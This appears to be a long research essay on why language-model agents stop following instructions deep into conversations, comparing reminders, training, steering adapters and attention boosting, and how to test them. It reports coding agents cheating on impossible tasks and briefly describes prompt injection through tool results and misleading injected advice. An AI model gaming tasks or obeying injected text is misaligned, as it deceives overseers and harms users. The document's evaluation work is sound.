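*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on agents doing long tasks with tools. A second model, called a memory agent, watched every step and kept notes on requirements, discoveries and failed attempts. Before each of the working agent's decisions, the memory agent either inserted a short reminder or stayed silent. In one task, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the records showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, the working agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim. When the memory agent was running, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified records.

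Reminders written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer-service tasks. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent doing the tasks, its success rate rose by only 2.4 points on the command-line tasks (two more tasks) and 2.5 points on the customer-service tasks (seven more).

Opus 4.6 is the more capable model, so when it assists Sonnet 4.5, some of the gain may come from its better judgement rather than its notes. When it assists another copy of itself, it has no such advantage, and most of the gain disappears. The smaller gain also fits the view that reminders matter less as models improve, but two tasks out of 85 could easily be chance.

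These rates measure task success, not adherence to instructions. An agent can obey every instruction and still fail to fix a bug, and many of the reminders were about facts or failed attempts, not instructions. The experiment also didn't measure the agents at different depths, so it can't show how much they had declined before the reminders helped them.

Wu and colleagues tested variations of their method on the customer-service tasks, with Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent. The full system scored 61.2% in this comparison. A version that had to insert a reminder at every step scored 61.5%, so choosing when to insert one made no clear difference overall. Leins and colleagues also found no clear difference from triggered timing. A version that kept no notes and advised the agent based on recent messages scored 60.8%. The results varied between airline, retail and telecom tasks, but the similar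 overall scores suggest that a second opinion may have helped about as much as a reminder of something forgotten.

### Costs and side effects

A short reminder on a fixed schedule takes little compute, but the more elaborate methods take much more. Wu and colleagues ran an additional frontier model at every step of the task. The triggered methods that Leins and colleagues tested needed four judge models to rate each stretch of conversation, sometimes to decide whether to insert just two sentences. Neither experiment clearly showed that choosing the moment carefully helped enough to justify the extra compute.

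Reminders from a smaller model can reduce performance. When Wu and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent, writing reminders for a larger Qwen model, the number of practice tasks the larger model solved dropped from 56 to 54. With a trained memory agent, it solved 58. These differences are small, but the transcripts show how reminders can interfere. The memory agent sometimes presented a guess as fact, repeated information the working agent already had, or raised an unnecessary concern that led to extra checking. Advice without notes cut success on the airline tasks from 68% to 62%, a difference of three tasks out of 50.

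Attending to a rule may also make a model worse at its task. In Mittal's tests with one maths problem per prompt, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% with no formatting rule to 86% with a rule and a reminder, and the other two models lost 3 and 11 points. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 6 to 10 points, while accuracy on trivia hardly changed. These losses may come from following the rule and not from the reminder, because the higher figures are for prompts without a formatting rule. Mittal also reports that o4-mini's accuracy on maths fell from 93% to 27%, but that comparison is misleading because the first figure is for prompts with one problem and the second is for prompts with three.

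Inserted text does the most damage when it is wrong. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave plausible but incorrect advice to agents doing tasks on websites. When the advice was shown at every step, the success rate fell by 20.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 14.9 points for Gemini-3-Flash. Across five models, the agent's first action followed the bad advice in 63 to 72% of cases. Weaker models followed it about as often as stronger ones, but their success rates fell less because they would have failed many of the tasks anyway. For Qwen3.5-27B, advice shown at every step did more harm than advice shown only at the first.

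This test was deliberately harsh. It used incorrect reminders, which nobody would write on purpose, and 77 tasks that Chen and colleagues had picked because inserted advice could change the outcome. More routine inserted text, in the form of notes that software had generated from earlier attempts, made little difference on a broader set of 684 tasks. Its average effect was between a loss of 2.3 points and a gain of 1.7.

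A reminder is more likely to become wrong because the user changes the rule, as in Zhu and Yuan's test of outdated reminders. The experiment on bad advice suggests that repeating the old rule at every step could make it harder for the model to recover from that error.

### What a recovery proves

If a model follows a rule again after a reminder at turn 20, it was still capable of doing so, and the conversation hadn't become too long for it to act on that kind of instruction. It just didn't apply the rule without prompting.

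Zhu and Yuan couldn't repair many of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures by restating the rule. Loss of influence over distance can't easily explain those failures. The model may have been copying its own earlier mistakes, or the rule may have been hard for it at any depth. For example, repeating a request for exactly 50 words won't correct a model's miscounting.

Recoveries can also make a reminder look more effective than it is, because some would have happened by chance. If the assistant would run the tests on a second try in 70% of the failed cases without a reminder, and in 85% with one, the reminder adds only 15 percentage points. Leins and colleagues avoided this error by comparing whole groups of conversations, as did Mittal in the smaller experiment. But neither tested an unrelated message of the same length, which would show whether any interruption near the end of the text has some effect.

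Even with those controls, a recovery would not undo the original failure. The programmer who stated the rule at the start wanted the assistant to run the tests without being asked again, and at turn 20 it didn't run them.

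## Whether training or changes to attention can replace reminders

A replacement for reminders must keep the coding assistant running the tests at turn 20 when the programmer has stated the rule only once. To show that a method does this, researchers need to measure adherence at several depths, with and without the method, and never restate the rule, but few have done so. Yang's StateIF still has the best result of this kind, with adherence falling about 3 points over 30 turns. None of the methods below has eliminated the fall, and several work by supplying something very like a reminder.

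### Practice on multi-turn conversations

The most direct remedy is to train the model to follow rules from earlier in a conversation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program or a judge model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the prompt is a conversation in which the user stated a rule several turns ago and nobody has repeated it, an answer scores high only if it still follows the rule.

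In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) give a detailed recipe for this kind of training. They started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and built 13,000 conversations averaging 6.1 turns. One model played the user, while the open model playing the assistant varied between conversations. The simulated user tried to make the assistant fail by piling up instructions, revising earlier ones and adding distractions. In some conversations, it also challenged a system prompt that the assistant had to keep following.

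Only the final reply in each conversation is scored, using a short checklist (2.7 items on average) of what that reply must do. A program checks mechanical items, such as forbidden words, and a judge model checks the rest, such as whether the reply avoids shellfish dishes because the user mentioned an allergy in turn 1. The reply scores 1 if it passes every item and 0 otherwise. When the researchers tried adding optional items, the model began to write long, padded replies that touched on everything, so they kept only the necessary items.

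During training the model writes 16 replies to each conversation, and the training method compares each reply's score R with the scores of the whole group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 replies pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing reply then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58, so training makes the passing replies more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Chang and colleagues therefore removed conversations that the model already handled more than 80% of the time and those that a stronger model couldn't handle in four attempts.

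They trained the model for 90 steps on these conversations mixed with 14,000 single messages with strict formatting rules. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 31.1 to 55.8. On AdvancedIF, which includes multi-turn instructions and system prompts, it rose from 45.5 to 62.9. Scores on two reasoning tests barely changed. The training reward was still rising when the run ended.

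These large gains are averages over whole tests, so we can't tell from them whether decay shrank. Suppose a model's adherence is 60% at turn 2 and 40% at turn 6, and training raises these to 85% and 65%. The average has risen by 25 points, but adherence still falls by 20 points between the two turns. Training on single messages may also account for part of the improvement. Six turns is also short compared with the 50 in SEQUOR.

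Unlike a reminder, the recipe can give a model practice at not copying earlier mistakes. The earlier replies in each conversation come from models that the simulated user was trying to trip up, so some of them presumably break the rules, and the model being trained must follow the rules anyway to score well. If imitation causes much of the decay, this practice may matter more than practice at remembering.

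*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a similar exercise for a model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection's conversations cover four skills: keeping a standing instruction across turns, applying a conditional instruction only when its condition holds, combining a rule for the whole conversation with a request for one turn, and dropping an instruction the user has replaced. The model again writes only the last reply, which must satisfy every rule in force. The judge receives a list of those rules and a little context, so it doesn't have to find them in the conversation.

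Reflection reports that the model's score on a test called IFBench rose 24.7% over the course of this training. The match with Amazon's 24.7-point gain on MultiChallenge is a coincidence. IFBench consists of single messages, so the result shows that the model became better at following rules, including rules it hadn't practised, but not whether it follows them better deep into a conversation.

Training can also spread habits to conversations where they are unwanted. Reflection trained its model on tasks that required asking the user for missing information, and the model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection had to add two more graders to penalise this. In the single-message exercise, a model scored only by a program learned to satisfy the formatting rule without properly answering the request, so Reflection added a judge there too. Unlike a reminder,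 which an operator can delete, a trained habit takes more training to remove.

### Training a model to answer as if it had just heard everything

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train against a model's tendency to repeat the reasoning in its previous reply when the user supplies the facts of a problem in pieces or corrects an earlier mistake.

For each conversation they merge everything the user said into one message and check how often the model solves the problem in that form. They keep the conversation for training only if the merged message works better. The model then answers at the end of the original, unmerged conversation, and its reward has two parts. One is whether the answer is correct. The other is how likely the original model would have been to write that answer after reading the merged message. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities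 p₁ to pₙ, this second part is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The nth root stops long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens.

The merged message in effect repeats everything the user said, and the researchers use it during training and then remove it. They report that this works better than ordinary fine-tuning and that training on maths also helps with code. It would be a natural way to train a model to follow instructions without reminders, but they tested it on problems with a correct final answer, and collecting facts for one answer may be easier for a model than obeying a rule for 50 turns.

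They also trace more than 70% of multi-turn errors to the model's earlier replies, which supports imitation as a cause. That share is probably too high for conversations in general. GPT-4o assigned the causes, and the researchers had selected problems that the tested model usually solved from the merged message, which excluded many other kinds of error.

### Teaching a model to keep its own list

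*StateWise* measured adherence turn by turn. In its conversations of four to eight turns, the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, sometimes digressing in between. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Part of this drop may come from the number of rules, since up to three could apply at once.

The training has three stages. First the model learns to write a list of current and withdrawn rules, and to answer from such a list. Next it practises on new conversations and trains on the turns where its list is exactly right and its reply obeys every current rule without following a withdrawn one. These two stages left Llama more likely to follow withdrawn rules, so the third uses pairs of replies from the same point in a conversation. In most pairs, one reply follows a withdrawn rule and the other gets everything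 right, and training makes the correct reply more likely. This stage used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes on two GPUs.

The experiment directly compares training with reminders. In one version, the model was left untrained, and software added a correct list of the current rules to every user message. The table shows results for conversations in which six of the 18 kinds of rule were new to the trained model.

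| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Current rules followed | Withdrawn rules still followed | Conversations without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Untrained, reminded of the current rules at every turn | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |
| Trained | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Halfway between untrained and trained | 88.5% | 15.2% | 41.3% |

Reminders did better than training on current rules but worse on withdrawn ones. The two-point difference in error-free conversations could easily be chance. With another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, training clearly produced more error-free conversations, 35.7% compared with 26.0% for reminders. The software that wrote the reminders also had an exact record of every rule change, which no real harness would have. When the reminders also listed the withdrawn rules, under a heading telling the model not to follow them, Llama followed 38.0%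 of them. A harness should therefore remove withdrawn rules from its reminders without mentioning that they were withdrawn.

Training raised adherence by 4 to 9 points across the eight turns, but most of the decline remained. Even if the gain was 4 points at turn 1 and 9 points at turn 8, the decline would have shrunk only from 23 points to 18.

The improvement also seems to depend on the list. When the model from the second stage answered without writing one, it completed only 24.0% of conversations without an error, fewer than before any training. As in StateIF, the model is in effect writing its own reminder, which uses tokens at every turn as an inserted one does. Asking for a list without training isn't enough, at least with a model this small. When asked, untrained Llama wrote an exactly correct list 0.3% of the time, and its share of error-free conversations fell from 27.5% to 8.8%.

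Although the training was meant to help the model keep instructions, it also lowered turn-3 accuracy on Multi-IF from 40.0% to 33.6%. In that test, rules build up over three turns and the user never withdraws any. Averaging the trained and untrained weights (last row of the table) raised accuracy to 40.7%, but the averaged model returned to withdrawn rules about as often as the untrained one.

StateIF's much flatter curve suggests that such a list can work better than it did in this experiment. But Yang used different models, and the rules stayed fixed, so the comparison doesn't show what made the difference.

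### Steering the model at every token

*DIAL* (2026) takes the instruction out of the conversation. It builds on an older technique called classifier-free guidance, which runs the model twice for each token, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. The combined probability of each possible next token is proportional to

p(without)^(1−α) × p(with)^α

where α sets the strength. Suppose the choice is between "Hello" and "Bonjour". The model gives "Bonjour" a 20% chance without an instruction to answer in French and 80% with it. Setting α to 1 leaves the figure at 80%, setting it to 0.5 gives 50%, and setting it to 2 gives 98.5%. The second run is expensive, and on a busy server this technique can cut the number of tokens produced per second by more than half.

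The new method trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to imitate the result in a single run. While a model processes a token, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The adapter reads the instruction separately and works out a direction u in which to push the hidden state h, and a threshold τ that says how far along that direction it should be. If the state falls short, the adapter makes up the difference:

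h′ = h + (τ − u·h)u

If u·h is 3 and τ is 5, the adapter adds 2u. If u·h is above 5, it adds nothing. A further step rescales the result. Because this happens at every token, the instruction never gets further away, and the adapter acts like a constant reminder that takes up no context.

*DIAL* reports that, in ten-turn conversations, steering every token with the adapter worked better than giving the model a concept such as "Shakespeare" in the first message only, even though the adapter had been trained only on single replies. This is encouraging evidence that steering can last over multiple turns, but ten turns is short, and lapses matter much less for a literary style than for a rule about running tests.

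The adapter is much weaker on exact rules. With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, ordinary prompting satisfied every instruction in 72.8% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of checkable rules. The adapter alone reached 53.8% at its strongest setting. It would be a poor way to keep a chatbot speaking French, for example, because it succeeded on only 12.9% of rules about which language to use, compared with 93.5% for prompting.

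Prompting and the adapter worked best together. At a moderate setting, the combination reached 76.9% on Gemma, and it beat prompting alone on five of the six models tested. These results come from single messages, but they suggest that steering complements a written instruction rather than replacing it. However, in a test of personalities such as "humorous", adding the adapter at full strength to the prompt lowered Gemma's average coherence from 84 to 68 out of 100.

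### Giving the instruction more attention

If instructions fade because they receive less attention, increasing that attention could help. Li and colleagues tried this in 2024 with split-softmax, a method that needs no training and increases the weight on the system prompt while the model generates text. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before each user message and with classifier-free guidance, and found that it offered a better balance between following the prompt and performing well on other tasks. The two goals conflict because any attention added to the system prompt is taken from the rest of the conversation. Like their measurements of drift, this evidence is dated.

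Xiang gives a theoretical reason to expect fading. If token i has score sᵢ, its attention weight is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all tokens j. If no two scores differ by more than Δ, then in a context of n tokens, a single token's weight can't exceed e^Δ/n, and a prompt of P tokens can't receive more than Pe^Δ/n in total. This limit falls as the conversation grows, even if the prompt's tokens have the highest scores.

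The prompt can also influence the model indirectly, because later tokens pick up information about it and pass it on. Xiang proves that this relay slows the fading only a little. In a model with L layers, after t further tokens, the difference that a prompt makes to the hidden state is at most a constant times

P(log t)^(L−1)/t

The theorem assumes that attention scores stay within a fixed range and that hidden states don't shrink towards zero before the model rescales them. Xiang checked that both assumptions held for the text used in the measurements.

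This theorem has little bearing on whether unrepeated instructions survive in real conversations, because its limit starts to matter only when t is far larger than Pe^Δ. With a 200-token prompt and a Δ of 10, Pe^Δ is about 4.4 million tokens. Xiang acknowledges that the bound is uninformative at the lengths measured, which were around 2,000 tokens or less. Xiang observed slower fading in trained models, where making the text ten times longer reduced the prompt's trace to between 20% and 28% of its earlier size.

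The theorem also assumes that the later text is fixed. In a real conversation, the model can imitate its own earlier replies, so a model told to answer in French can keep doing so after the instruction has faded from its hidden state.

Xiang's remedy adds log t to the score of each prompt token. Since e^(s + log t) equals t × e^s, this cancels the dilution. It also lets scores grow without limit, so the theorem no longer applies. A mild version made a very small Qwen model much better at keeping long answers entirely in French and only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. But the model began to echo the instruction in its answers, which users would find odd.

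In multi-turn conversations, boosting attention to an instruction more as it became more distant tended to raise adherence, but a constant boost of the same average size did just as well. If growing distance were the main problem, the boost that grew with distance should have had an advantage. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from extra attention in general. The remedy is therefore more like stating an instruction more forcefully than like correcting decay.

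### Reminders depend on training too

Training and reminders are hard to separate, because training determines how a model responds to a reminder. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. This text reaches the model as a tool result. Anthropic's documentation warns that the two models may therefore treat a system message placed right after a tool result as untrusted and ignore it.

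Agent harnesses often put reminders after tool results, because agents spend most of their time calling tools. If a coding assistant runs on Sonnet 5.5 and the harness adds "Run the tests after each edit" after the result of every edit, the model may mistake the operator's reminder for text from an attacker.

Anthropic's workaround is mainly for messages users type while the agent is working. It recommends putting the user's words in the same user message as the tool results. For reminders from the harness, Anthropic still recommends a separate system message after that user message. When the user hasn't typed anything, the reminder comes directly after a tool result, where these models may ignore it. Developers who move to either model should check that their reminders still work, since adherence with reminders could fall even if the new model follows instructions better without them.

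The wording of a reminder matters for the same reason. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so its documentation advises developers to state what has changed and to avoid lines such as "ignore what the user said". Training can also make reminders more effective. Chang and colleagues rewarded their model for following a system prompt that the user challenged, and Reflection put the rule in the developer's message in 70% of its single-message tasks. Such training should make a model more likely to follow reminders from the operator.

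### Access, cost and unforeseen rules

The table compares options for getting a model to keep following an instruction. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

| Option | Who can use it | Main cost | How soon it works | Rules nobody planned for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Anyone who controls the harness | Extra tokens, usually few | The same day | Covered only if software finds them in the conversation |
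| Reinforcement learning | The model's developer, or anyone with its weights | From a few GPU-hours to weeks on thousands of GPUs | When the retrained model is ready | Potentially any rule in the context |
| Steering adapter | Anyone running the model's weights | About 30 to 150 GPU-hours once, then slightly slower replies | At once for a new instruction, after the adapter exists | Covered only if someone gives them to the adapter |
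| Extra attention | Anyone who can change how the model runs | Little computing, some loss of quality | At once | Every rule in the boosted text, and none outside it |

The training method in *StateWise* is at the low end for compute. Its three stages took about five GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the work of generating the conversations. The method combines fine-tuning with preference pairs and isn't strictly reinforcement learning, but the same people could use it. At the high end, Reflection ran its reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, though instruction following was a small part of that training.

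Most operators lack the access to use these methods themselves. A company that builds its product on Claude or ChatGPT cannot retrain the model, attach an adapter, or change the model's attention, so its product will use these methods only if the model's developer adopts them.

The best argument for training is that it could cover instructions that the other methods miss. No reminder template mentions the programmer's rule about the billing folder, and an adapter wouldn't include it either unless someone supplied it. Boosting attention to the system prompt might even hurt, because the rule is in a user message, which would get less attention. A model that had learned to keep standing instructions in general could follow this one without anyone's help.

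It is uncertain how well that learning carries over to unfamiliar rules. In *StateWise*, training raised the share of error-free conversations by 28 percentage points when every kind of rule was familiar, but by only 8 when a third of them were new. The trained model's list of rules was exactly right 89% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. All of these were formatting rules that a program could check, which are very different from a ban on touching a folder. Larger models may generalise better, as Reflection's gain on IFBench suggests, but that gain was measured on single messages.

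*StateWise* gave reminders only to the untrained model, so an experiment would have to give them to the trained one to show whether they still helped. If reminders made no difference to the trained model at turn 8, and without them it followed the rule as well as it had at turn 1, an operator could reasonably drop them for that kind of rule. Gemma 4 31B came close to that standard in Gamage's test, with almost no decay over 25 turns, so a model can keep following some instructions without reminders. The test can't show what in Gemma's training was responsible.

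## Whether tests should be run with reminders removed

A test can hide instruction decay only if something in it restates the instruction. This is a concern for tests that run a model inside a full harness, as tests of coding agents and finished products often do, but not for several well-known tests of long conversations, which contain no reminders.

### What current tests include

In SEQUOR's simplest condition, the user states a rule once and never mentions it again. SysBench and MultiChallenge, two older tests that Yang also used, work similarly. SysBench gives the model a system message and scores the next five turns. One category in MultiChallenge tests whether a model retains an earlier instruction.

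Tests like these show decay directly. On SysBench, Yang found that the untrained Qwen3-4B followed its instructions 70.5% of the time at turn 1 but only 52.3% at turn 5. SysBench also has a stricter score that counts only the turns before the first failure, so a model that fails only at turn 3 of five gets credit for two turns. Qwen3-32B followed its instructions on 73.7% of turns but scored 50.4% on the stricter measure. The stricter score is more relevant when one lapse can spoil the work that follows.

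Tests of coding agents usually include much more software. *OctoBench* (2026) runs agents on 217 tasks in three types of harness and applies 7,098 checks, about 33 per task. It scores rule-following separately from task success, and it found a consistent gap between the two across eight models. Many of the rules come from the harness, so removing the harness would also remove much of what the test measures.

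*MTAC-IFBench* (2026) compares eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, and finds that the models generally follow instructions better in Claude Code. But the harnesses differ in far more than their reminders, so the comparison can't show how much the reminders contribute.

The same test found that rules in a project's policy files decayed much less over successive turns than rules in the user's messages. Critics might expect this if harnesses keep project rules in view while the user's requests end up further back in the conversation. But the two groups of rules may also have differed in difficulty. Gamage's agents also read their rules from a policy file, and some of those rules decayed badly.

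*Harness-IF* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It has 60 multi-turn items and varies where a rule appears among five places, including the system prompt and the user's message. It also has a "zero-injection" branch, whose results don't count towards the main scores. Judging by its name, this branch leaves the rule out to show how often an agent would comply anyway. That baseline is useful, but a test without reminders would still give the agent the rule once.

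### Testing the product or the model

Defenders of reminders can argue that a test should match the system people use. If an operator wants to know how often its assistant will skip running a project's tests next month, and the harness will still be sending reminders then, testing without them gives the wrong answer. Removing reminders also doesn't make an agent neutral, because somebody still has to choose its system prompt, its tools and the point at which compaction begins. A harness without its reminders may be a combination that nobody would ship.

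Critics can reply that a score measured with reminders doesn't predict how a model will behave in another harness, under a rule that no reminder covers, or after an update breaks the reminders. The score also doesn't show whether a reminder still has any effect, which developers need to know when they retest parts of a harness as models improve.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different decisions. It is a mistake to use a score meant for one decision to make the other, such as choosing a model for a new harness based on its results in an old one. An evaluator who publishes a single score should at least state whether reminders were on.

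### Models that expect a reminder

Removing reminders may also test the model in a situation that did not occur in its training. If its training conversations always included a reminder after 20 turns, a test without one measures both decay and the model's response to the unfamiliar absence of a reminder.

Yang ran into a related problem while building StateIF. To produce good training examples, Yang gave the model that wrote them a hint about which instructions were in force, then left the hint out of the examples. In an early version, 35.4% of the written reasoning copied a status word from the hint, and about half referred to the hint as a separate document. A model trained on those examples could learn to consult a document that wasn't there. Yang reworded the hint and discarded the affected examples. Because the habit could survive the first stage of training, Yang also penalised such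 references in later training.

This shows that text used to prepare a model's training can affect its behaviour after the text is removed. It doesn't show that commercial models depend on reminders in this way, and how often they encounter reminders in training is uncertain. But the prompt can lead a model to expect reminders even if training doesn't. Anthropic's system prompt for claude.ai describes the long conversation reminder, so an evaluator who removed only the reminder would leave Claude with a description of a message it never receives. A careful evaluator would run the test both with and without that description.

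Unusual behaviour in a test without reminders may be a real result rather than an error in the test, since an operator whose harness sends no reminders will get the same behaviour, whatever its cause. A researcher who wants to attribute it to decay should check whether the model also does badly at turn 2, before distance from the instruction could matter.

### Calculating the reminder effect

Let W be adherence with reminders, N adherence without them, and E the reminder effect, W − N. If a share f of the reminders fails to arrive, expected adherence is

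(1 − f)W + fN = W − fE

The effect is therefore also how much adherence drops when a reminder is missing. In the following invented example, models X and Y have the same adherence at turn 20 as long as they receive every reminder.

| At turn 20 | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence with reminders | 92% | 92% |
| Adherence without reminders | 60% | 90% |
| Reminder effect | 32 points | 2 points |
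| Expected adherence if one reminder in ten is missing | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Expected adherence if half are missing | 76% | 91% |

With every reminder in place, models X and Y each break the rule 80 times in 1,000 responses. When one reminder in ten is missing, X breaks it 112 times and Y 82 times. An operator with a reliable harness could reasonably choose X if it were cheaper or better at the task, but someone building a new harness would have a strong reason to choose Y.

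The formula assumes that reminders go missing at random and that each loss affects only one response, but these assumptions may not hold. A detector may miss the situations in which the model most needs a reminder, which would make the real figure worse than 88.8%. The model may also violate the instruction after one missing reminder and then copy that violation in later responses. But if earlier reminders stay in the history, losing the latest one may have very little effect.

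Small effects take many conversations to measure. With 200 independent conversations in each condition, the margin of error is about 8 points for X's reminder effect and 6 points for Y's. That is precise enough to show that X depends on its reminders, but Y's measured effect is only 2 points, so its true effect could be zero. Narrowing Y's margin to 2 points would take about 1,600 conversations in each condition, though fewer might be enough if the evaluator used the same scenarios in both.

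A large effect isn't always a bad sign, either. *Claude Code*, a web page summarising Anthropic's findings about its coding assistant, reports a test of an added instruction rather than a reminder. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% of the time when the prompt told it not to. Opus 4.6's rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%. The instruction had more than twice the effect on Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview cheated less in both conditions. Evaluators should therefore publish adherence both with and without the reminder, not just the difference.

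### Anthropic's file-reading reminder

Anthropic tested a reminder in Claude Code and then withdrew it from some models. The reminder concerned malicious code, not instruction decay. Whenever Claude opened a file, the harness added a message to the result telling it to consider whether the file was malicious.

In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared each model with and without two safeguards, the file-reading reminder and a system prompt with extra instructions. One group of requests sounded harmless but involved a malicious file, such as improving the error handling in a file containing malware. Without the safeguards, Sonnet 4 refused 77.0% of these requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 52.4%. With both safeguards, the rates were 95.3% and 96.3%.

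This real case resembles that of models X and Y. The two models would have scored about the same in a test with the safeguards on, although one was much weaker without them. Anthropic published the results with and without the safeguards, so readers could see the difference.

For later models, Anthropic ran each of 49 malicious requests ten times. The table combines results from the Opus 4.6 system card with those Anthropic published for Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026.

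| Model | Refused without either safeguard | Refused with both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 99.6% | 16.4 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 79.3% | 99.4% | 20.1 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 97.4% | 19.6 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 96.7% | 27.3 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% | 95.1% | 32.0 points |

The best and worst models score 20 points apart without the safeguards. Adding the safeguards brings every model close to the maximum score and narrows the gap to less than 5 points, which makes the models hard to distinguish. This is a practical reason to keep a version of the test without safeguards, even for a company that would never release a model without them.

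The same models also completed more of the legitimate security tasks with the safeguards on, with Opus 4.6 going from 91.8% to 95.6%, so the safeguards didn't simply make the models refuse everything. We can't tell from the table how much the reminder contributed, because Anthropic added it together with the system prompt. Anthropic decided to keep both for Opus 4.6.

Two months later, in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the reminder's effect separately. It ran the test with the Claude Code system prompt always on and found that the reminder gave no additional security benefit for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6. Anthropic decided to use the reminder only with models that it makes safer. The combined test couldn't have revealed that the reminder Anthropic chose to keep for Opus 4.6 in February was apparently adding no security benefit.

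The finding shows only that the reminder was redundant when the system prompt was present. The reminder might still have helped without that prompt. The test also did not measure how far a conversation had moved on from an earlier instruction, so it provides no evidence that these models can do without reminders in long sessions.

Anthropic also published only the better result for each model. Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of the malicious requests and Opus 4.6 refused 83.3%, both without the reminder, while Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9% with it. Readers can tell that the reminder helped Sonnet 4.6, but not by how much. In the June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a score of 76.6% for Sonnet 4.6, with the system prompt on and without additional safeguards. The drop of about 4 points may reflect the missing reminder, but Anthropic had also updated the test.

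Comparing results with and without a safeguard is only useful if everything else in the test stays the same. Opus 4.6 scored 83.2% in February without any safeguards and 83.3% in April with the system prompt, but this doesn't show that the system prompt did nothing, because Anthropic had added 12 harder requests to the original 49. If Opus 4.6 still refused nearly all of the old requests, it must have refused only about a sixth of the new ones. Anthropic confirms that earlier models struggled with new requests to create ransomware.

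### The same model in two settings

Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports some results both for the API without a system prompt and for claude.ai. The gap between the two scores for acknowledging other political views grew from about 7 points for Sonnet 5 to about 19 for Sonnet 5.5.

The same test, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, gives a different result for even-handedness. This measures whether Claude answers both requests in a pair with similar depth and quality. Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% through the API and 95.7% on claude.ai, a gap of 9.5 points. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% and 99.0%, a gap of 1.1 points. Between the two versions, Claude came to depend less on the system prompt for even-handedness and more for another behaviour, so a single figure for how much a model relies on its prompt would have hidden both changes.

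These results show how much a ranking can depend on the setting. They aren't reminder effects, since the API tests contained no instruction that could have decayed. The next table, from the Sonnet 5 system card, gives the share of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
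| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

The model with the highest score through the API has the lowest score on claude.ai, while Fable 5 has the lowest score through the API and the highest on claude.ai. The margins of error are wide, so chance may account for part of the reordering. Even so, neither set of scores is a sound basis for predicting the other.

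The unsupported test also exposed a weakness related to conversation length. Anthropic examined conversations in which a user showed signs of distress early and later asked something that could elicit information about a suicide method. Sonnet 5 recognised the risky context about as often as Sonnet 4.6, but it acted on it less consistently later and more often gave details relevant to a method. The claude.ai prompt mitigates this weakness, so a test on claude.ai alone could easily have missed it. Anthropic still lists it as something it might improve in the model itself.

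Added text can also make results worse. In long conversations about child safety, Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately 92% of the time through the API and 85% on claude.ai. In a test of conversations about elections, Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 scored 93% through the API and 87% on claude.ai. Some of this difference may be chance, but evaluators shouldn't assume that models always score higher with added text.

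### A test with reminders on, off and failing

A better test would keep the model, system prompt, tools and tasks fixed and change only the instruction and its reminders. It would need these conditions:

- The agent never receives the rule.
- The agent receives the rule once, with no reminders.
- The harness sends reminders as it would in the product.
- The harness sends reminders, but one in ten fails to arrive.
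- The harness sends reminders until turn 15 and then stops.

Running the tasks without the rule shows whether the test can detect a failure to follow it. If the rule is to leave the billing folder alone, but the tasks never give the agent a reason to open that folder, the agent will appear to obey perfectly whether or not it remembers the rule. The evaluator should design tasks that give the agent a reason to break each prohibition, and measure adherence as the share of those opportunities in which it complies.

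Running the test with some reminders missing checks the formula. If model X scored 88.8%, each missing reminder would be lowering the score by about as much as the formula predicts. If it scored 80%, the reminders might be missing where they matter most, or one lapse might be leading to others. Stopping the reminders at turn 15 tests for a different problem. If a model does worse at turn 20 after losing its reminders than it does without ever having had them, it may have come to rely on them during the conversation, or it may be responding to their absence as if the rule no longer applied.

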